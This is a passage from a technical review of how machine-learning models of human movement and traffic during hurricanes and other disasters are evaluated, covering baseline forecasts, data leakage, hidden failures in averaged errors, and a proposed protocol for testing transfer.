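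Splitting the data by time doesn't remove all the overlap between training and test sets, because people repeat their trips. Luca, Pappalardo and colleagues (2022) examined five public datasets in *Trajectory Test-Train Overlap in Next-Location Prediction Datasets*. In their methods section, they describe training on each person's earliest trajectories and testing on the latest, although elsewhere in the paper they call the split random. Between 43 and 72 per cent of test trajectories, depending on the dataset, shared at least half their points with a training trajectory.

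The table shows how often the true next place was among the top five predictions for two of these datasets. The Markov chain is a simple method that counts how often people went from one place to another in the training data.

| Data and model | All trips | Overlap below 20% | Overlap of 80% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York check-ins, Markov chain | 24.5% | 4.5% | 88.9% |
| New York check-ins, DeepMove | 25.9% | 5.1% | 87.3% |
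| Porto taxis, Markov chain | 30.9% | 11.3% | 48.2% |
| Porto taxis, DeepMove | 44.2% | 9.8% | 65.1% |

In Porto, DeepMove was 13 percentage points better than the Markov chain overall but slightly worse on unfamiliar trips. The overall score is a fair guide to an ordinary week, because most people will repeat familiar trips, but in a disaster the score on unfamiliar trips matters more. Luca and colleagues recommend reporting familiar and unfamiliar trips separately, with a Markov chain for comparison.

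Relative improvements can mislead when accuracy is low. Reranking one network's predictions using general laws of movement, such as people's preference for short trips, improved its accuracy on unfamiliar New York trips by 96 per cent, but only from 2.6 to 5.1 per cent.

Networks can also memorise individuals. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) found signs of this in three mobility datasets, including YJMob100K, even when the model was not overfitting. Tests should therefore include people whose data was not used in training. *MotiveMob* (2026) separates the trajectories that train the model, those that give it background on a new person, and those it has to predict. It also labels its test on people and a period covered in training as in-distribution, so readers won't mistake it for a test of transfer.

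### Simple forecasts for comparison

Traffic usually changes gradually, so a forecast that repeats the latest reading can be hard to beat over short periods, as *Unlocking air traffic flow prediction through microscopic aircraft-state modeling* (2026) notes. *Metropolis-Scale Road Network Datasets for Fine-Grained Urban Traffic Modeling* (2025) also compares its models with forecasts that repeat the value from one day or one week earlier. Neither the Irma nor the Ian study reports any of these forecasts for the evacuation.

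Comparing a model with one simple forecast is not enough, because the most accurate simple forecast varies between tests. In the EAST-Net tests, the model's error during the period that included Hurricane Dorian was 63 per cent lower than the error from repeating the latest reading, but only 19 per cent lower than the error from using the average for the time slot. In the New York blizzard data, repeating the latest reading was more accurate than using the average. A researcher who reported only the comparison with the less accurate forecast each time could make the improvement look more than twice as large.

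Advanced models can perform worse than simple forecasts even in normal conditions. *Time Series Foundation Models as Strong Baselines in Transportation Forecasting* (2026) found that Chronos-2 beat a simple forecast on most of 12 transport datasets, but on METR-LA, a Los Angeles traffic dataset, its mean absolute error was 12.6 per cent higher than that of the historical average. *A Critical Audit of Spatiotemporal Forecasting Benchmark Datasets and Models* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which simple methods performed about as well as graph networks.

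R² also compares a model with another forecast, but a very weak one that always predicts the average over all roads and hours. Suppose one road averages 4,000 vehicles an hour and another 1,000, and each varies by about 200. Always predicting each road's own average gives an R² of 0.98 without forecasting any change. All four networks that Rahman and Hasan tested on normal traffic had an R² of 0.98, although their RMSE ranged from 227 to 282.

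The most important comparison missing from the Irma and Ian studies is still a model trained on the evacuation data alone.

### Inputs known only afterwards

Rafi and Hasan give their traffic model the hours left before landfall, the distance to the landfall location and a marker for the day of landfall. During an evacuation, an agency has only forecasts of all three. Suppose a model has learned that traffic peaks 40 hours before landfall. If the forecast puts landfall 12 hours too late, the model will predict the peak 12 hours too late. This error won't show up in a test that uses the actual landfall time.

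Information from the future can also enter a model through choices made before training. Rahman and Hasan used an 18-hour delay between an evacuation order and people's departure, which came from an analysis of evacuation traffic. An agency forecasting during the storm would have had to estimate that delay from earlier storms. The Irma and Ian studies also filled gaps in the detector data by estimating missing values from the available ones. If they did this for all hours at once, readings from test hours could have influenced the training data.

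To keep a model from using information before it was available, researchers can record when each input became available as well as the time it describes. A forecast for 8 a.m. should use the hurricane advisory issued before 8 a.m., and should use a Facebook total only after its eight-hour block has ended. The ReMoE study compared forecast with actual hazard conditions, which shows how much accuracy depends on the weather forecast.

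### Critical hours and missing places

An average over a long test can hide a failure at the start of a disaster. Suppose a test lasts 20 days, and a model's forecasts are wrong by 1,000 people in the first six hours of a flood and by 100 in all other hours. Its mean absolute error is 111 and its RMSE is 150. A second model that is wrong by 160 people in every hour scores worse on both measures, although it would be far more useful when the flood begins.

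Average accuracy can hide a model's failures at particular times and the effect of a disaster's severity. Gunkel and colleagues describe a model of evacuation decisions that was reliable most of the time but clearly wrong just before and after a hurricane's landfall. In another study they review, accuracy in predicting movement was 82 per cent after small earthquakes and 75 per cent after large ones.

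Averaging over different forecast lengths can also hide which model is better for a particular purpose. For Hurricane Milton, the model in *Evacuation Traffic Prediction for Dynamic Transportation Networks over Multiple Hurricanes* had a lower RMSE than Rafi and Hasan's later model one hour ahead (281 against 294), but a higher RMSE over all six hours (460 against 426). Rafi and Hasan date the landfall to 10 October, but both tests covered only 7 and 8 October, so neither included the day before landfall.

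When detectors fail in places where prediction is difficult, those places drop out of the average error. The Ian study excluded detectors with more than 20 per cent of their readings missing or more than 40 per cent recorded as zero. If 200 of 1,000 detectors failed in the worst-hit areas, and the model's RMSE were 1,200 at those detectors and 300 at the rest, the published RMSE would be 300, while the true RMSE for the whole network would be 600.

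No scoring method can recover readings that a failed detector never took, but researchers can hide data from working detectors in the pattern of a real outage and compare the forecasts with the hidden readings. They can also report what share of detectors or phones each hourly score covers. Where the phone network failed, counts from shelters or roads can provide a check.

### The evidence in Gunkel and colleagues' review

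Gunkel and colleagues systematically reviewed machine-learning work on movement during disasters up to the end of 2023. They began with 8,608 search results and ended with 27 relevant papers. Some of these extended earlier ones, which left 23 distinct contributions.

Only two of these used transfer learning: Rahman and Hasan's Irma model and the method that matches areas of Tokyo and Osaka. The review had no quantitative disaster results to report for the second. Only one of the 23, Hao and Wang's hurricane model, has separate scores in the review's tables for familiar events, unseen events and unseen cities.

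Researchers disclosed their data for three of the 23 contributions (13 per cent) and made it available on request for another five. Gunkel and colleagues concluded that they couldn't rank the methods quantitatively, because the tasks and settings differed too much and outsiders couldn't run the models on the same data.

The review predates ReMoE and the Milton tests, which hold out whole disasters. Their results are still hard to combine, because the Milton tests measure traffic volumes and ReMoE measures recovery as a share of normal mobility.

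### Simulated movement with controlled changes

In real disasters, behaviour, roads and phone coverage may all change at once. Simulation lets researchers change one thing at a time. Hong, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *A causal intervention framework for synthesizing mobility data*, generate movements with a model in which a person either explores a new place or returns to a familiar one. The probability of exploring is

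p = ρS^(−γ)

where S is the number of places the person has already visited, and ρ and γ control the tendency to explore. With ρ = 0.6 and γ = 0.2, for example, someone who has visited ten places explores 38 per cent of the time. Halving ρ halves this to 19 per cent.

The rest of the model determines where people go. Explorers choose a place with a probability proportional to its popularity divided by the square of its distance, so they favour popular and nearby places. People who return to a familiar place choose one according to how often they have gone there from their current location.

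Hong and colleagues trained prediction networks on movements generated by a model, then changed part of that model and tested the same networks on the new movements. Accuracy varied with people's tendency to explore, their preferences among places and the order of their visits. Because the researchers made the changes themselves, they knew which aspect of behaviour had caused each difference in accuracy.

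A researcher could simulate enough disaster data to train a second model, which would separate the error caused by the mismatch between training and test data from the added difficulty of predicting a disaster. Deleting records while leaving the simulated movements unchanged would show the effect of a network failure. But simulated people follow the rules the researcher wrote, so success in a simulation does not show that a method will work in a real disaster.

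### A protocol for testing transfer

A test of transfer from normal times should separately vary whether the model learns from normal data and whether it learns from other hours of the disaster it has to predict. This requires four versions of the same network, all tested on the same hours. The RMSE values below are invented to show how to read the results.

| Training data | Nothing from the test hurricane | Other hours of the test hurricane added |
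|---|---|---|
| Past hurricanes only | 570 | 480 |
| Past hurricanes and normal data | 560 | 400 |

Here, normal data reduce the error by only 10 on a new hurricane, while data from the test hurricane reduce the second model's error by 160. If a study reported only the 400, readers could mistake most of this improvement for transfer. Normal data reduce the error by 80 once the model also has data from the test hurricane, so they might still be useful for fine-tuning during an evacuation.

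The full test would have seven steps:

1. Choose a disaster to predict and train only on data from before it. Remove ordinary days from the records of past disasters, so that the "past hurricanes only" version doesn't learn normal patterns from them.
2. Give all four versions the same inputs, using only information available when each forecast would have been issued.
3. For the right-hand column, divide the test disaster into blocks before making windows, and leave a gap of at least 12 hours around the test block.
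4. Compare the results with the latest reading, last week's value and the average for the time slot.
5. Repeat the test with the first six, 12 and 24 hours of outcomes from the disaster, counting each outcome only from when it would have arrived. This shows how much familiarity an agency could obtain in time.
6. Train each version many times from different random starting points, and report the poor runs as well as the average. In one of Platte and colleagues' tests, a setup with a good average did far worse than chance in its worst 5 per cent of runs.
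7. Report errors separately for the first hours, the peak and the recovery, and for areas with good and poor coverage. Then repeat everything for other disasters, followed by new cities and new types of hazard.

The strength of the evidence depends on the number of disasters tested, because hours from the same storm are not independent. If hurricanes are independent of each other and normal data makes no difference, a model that uses normal data would still outperform one that doesn't in at least ten of 12 hurricanes about 2 per cent of the time. With only four hurricanes, it would outperform the other model in all four about 6 per cent of the time.
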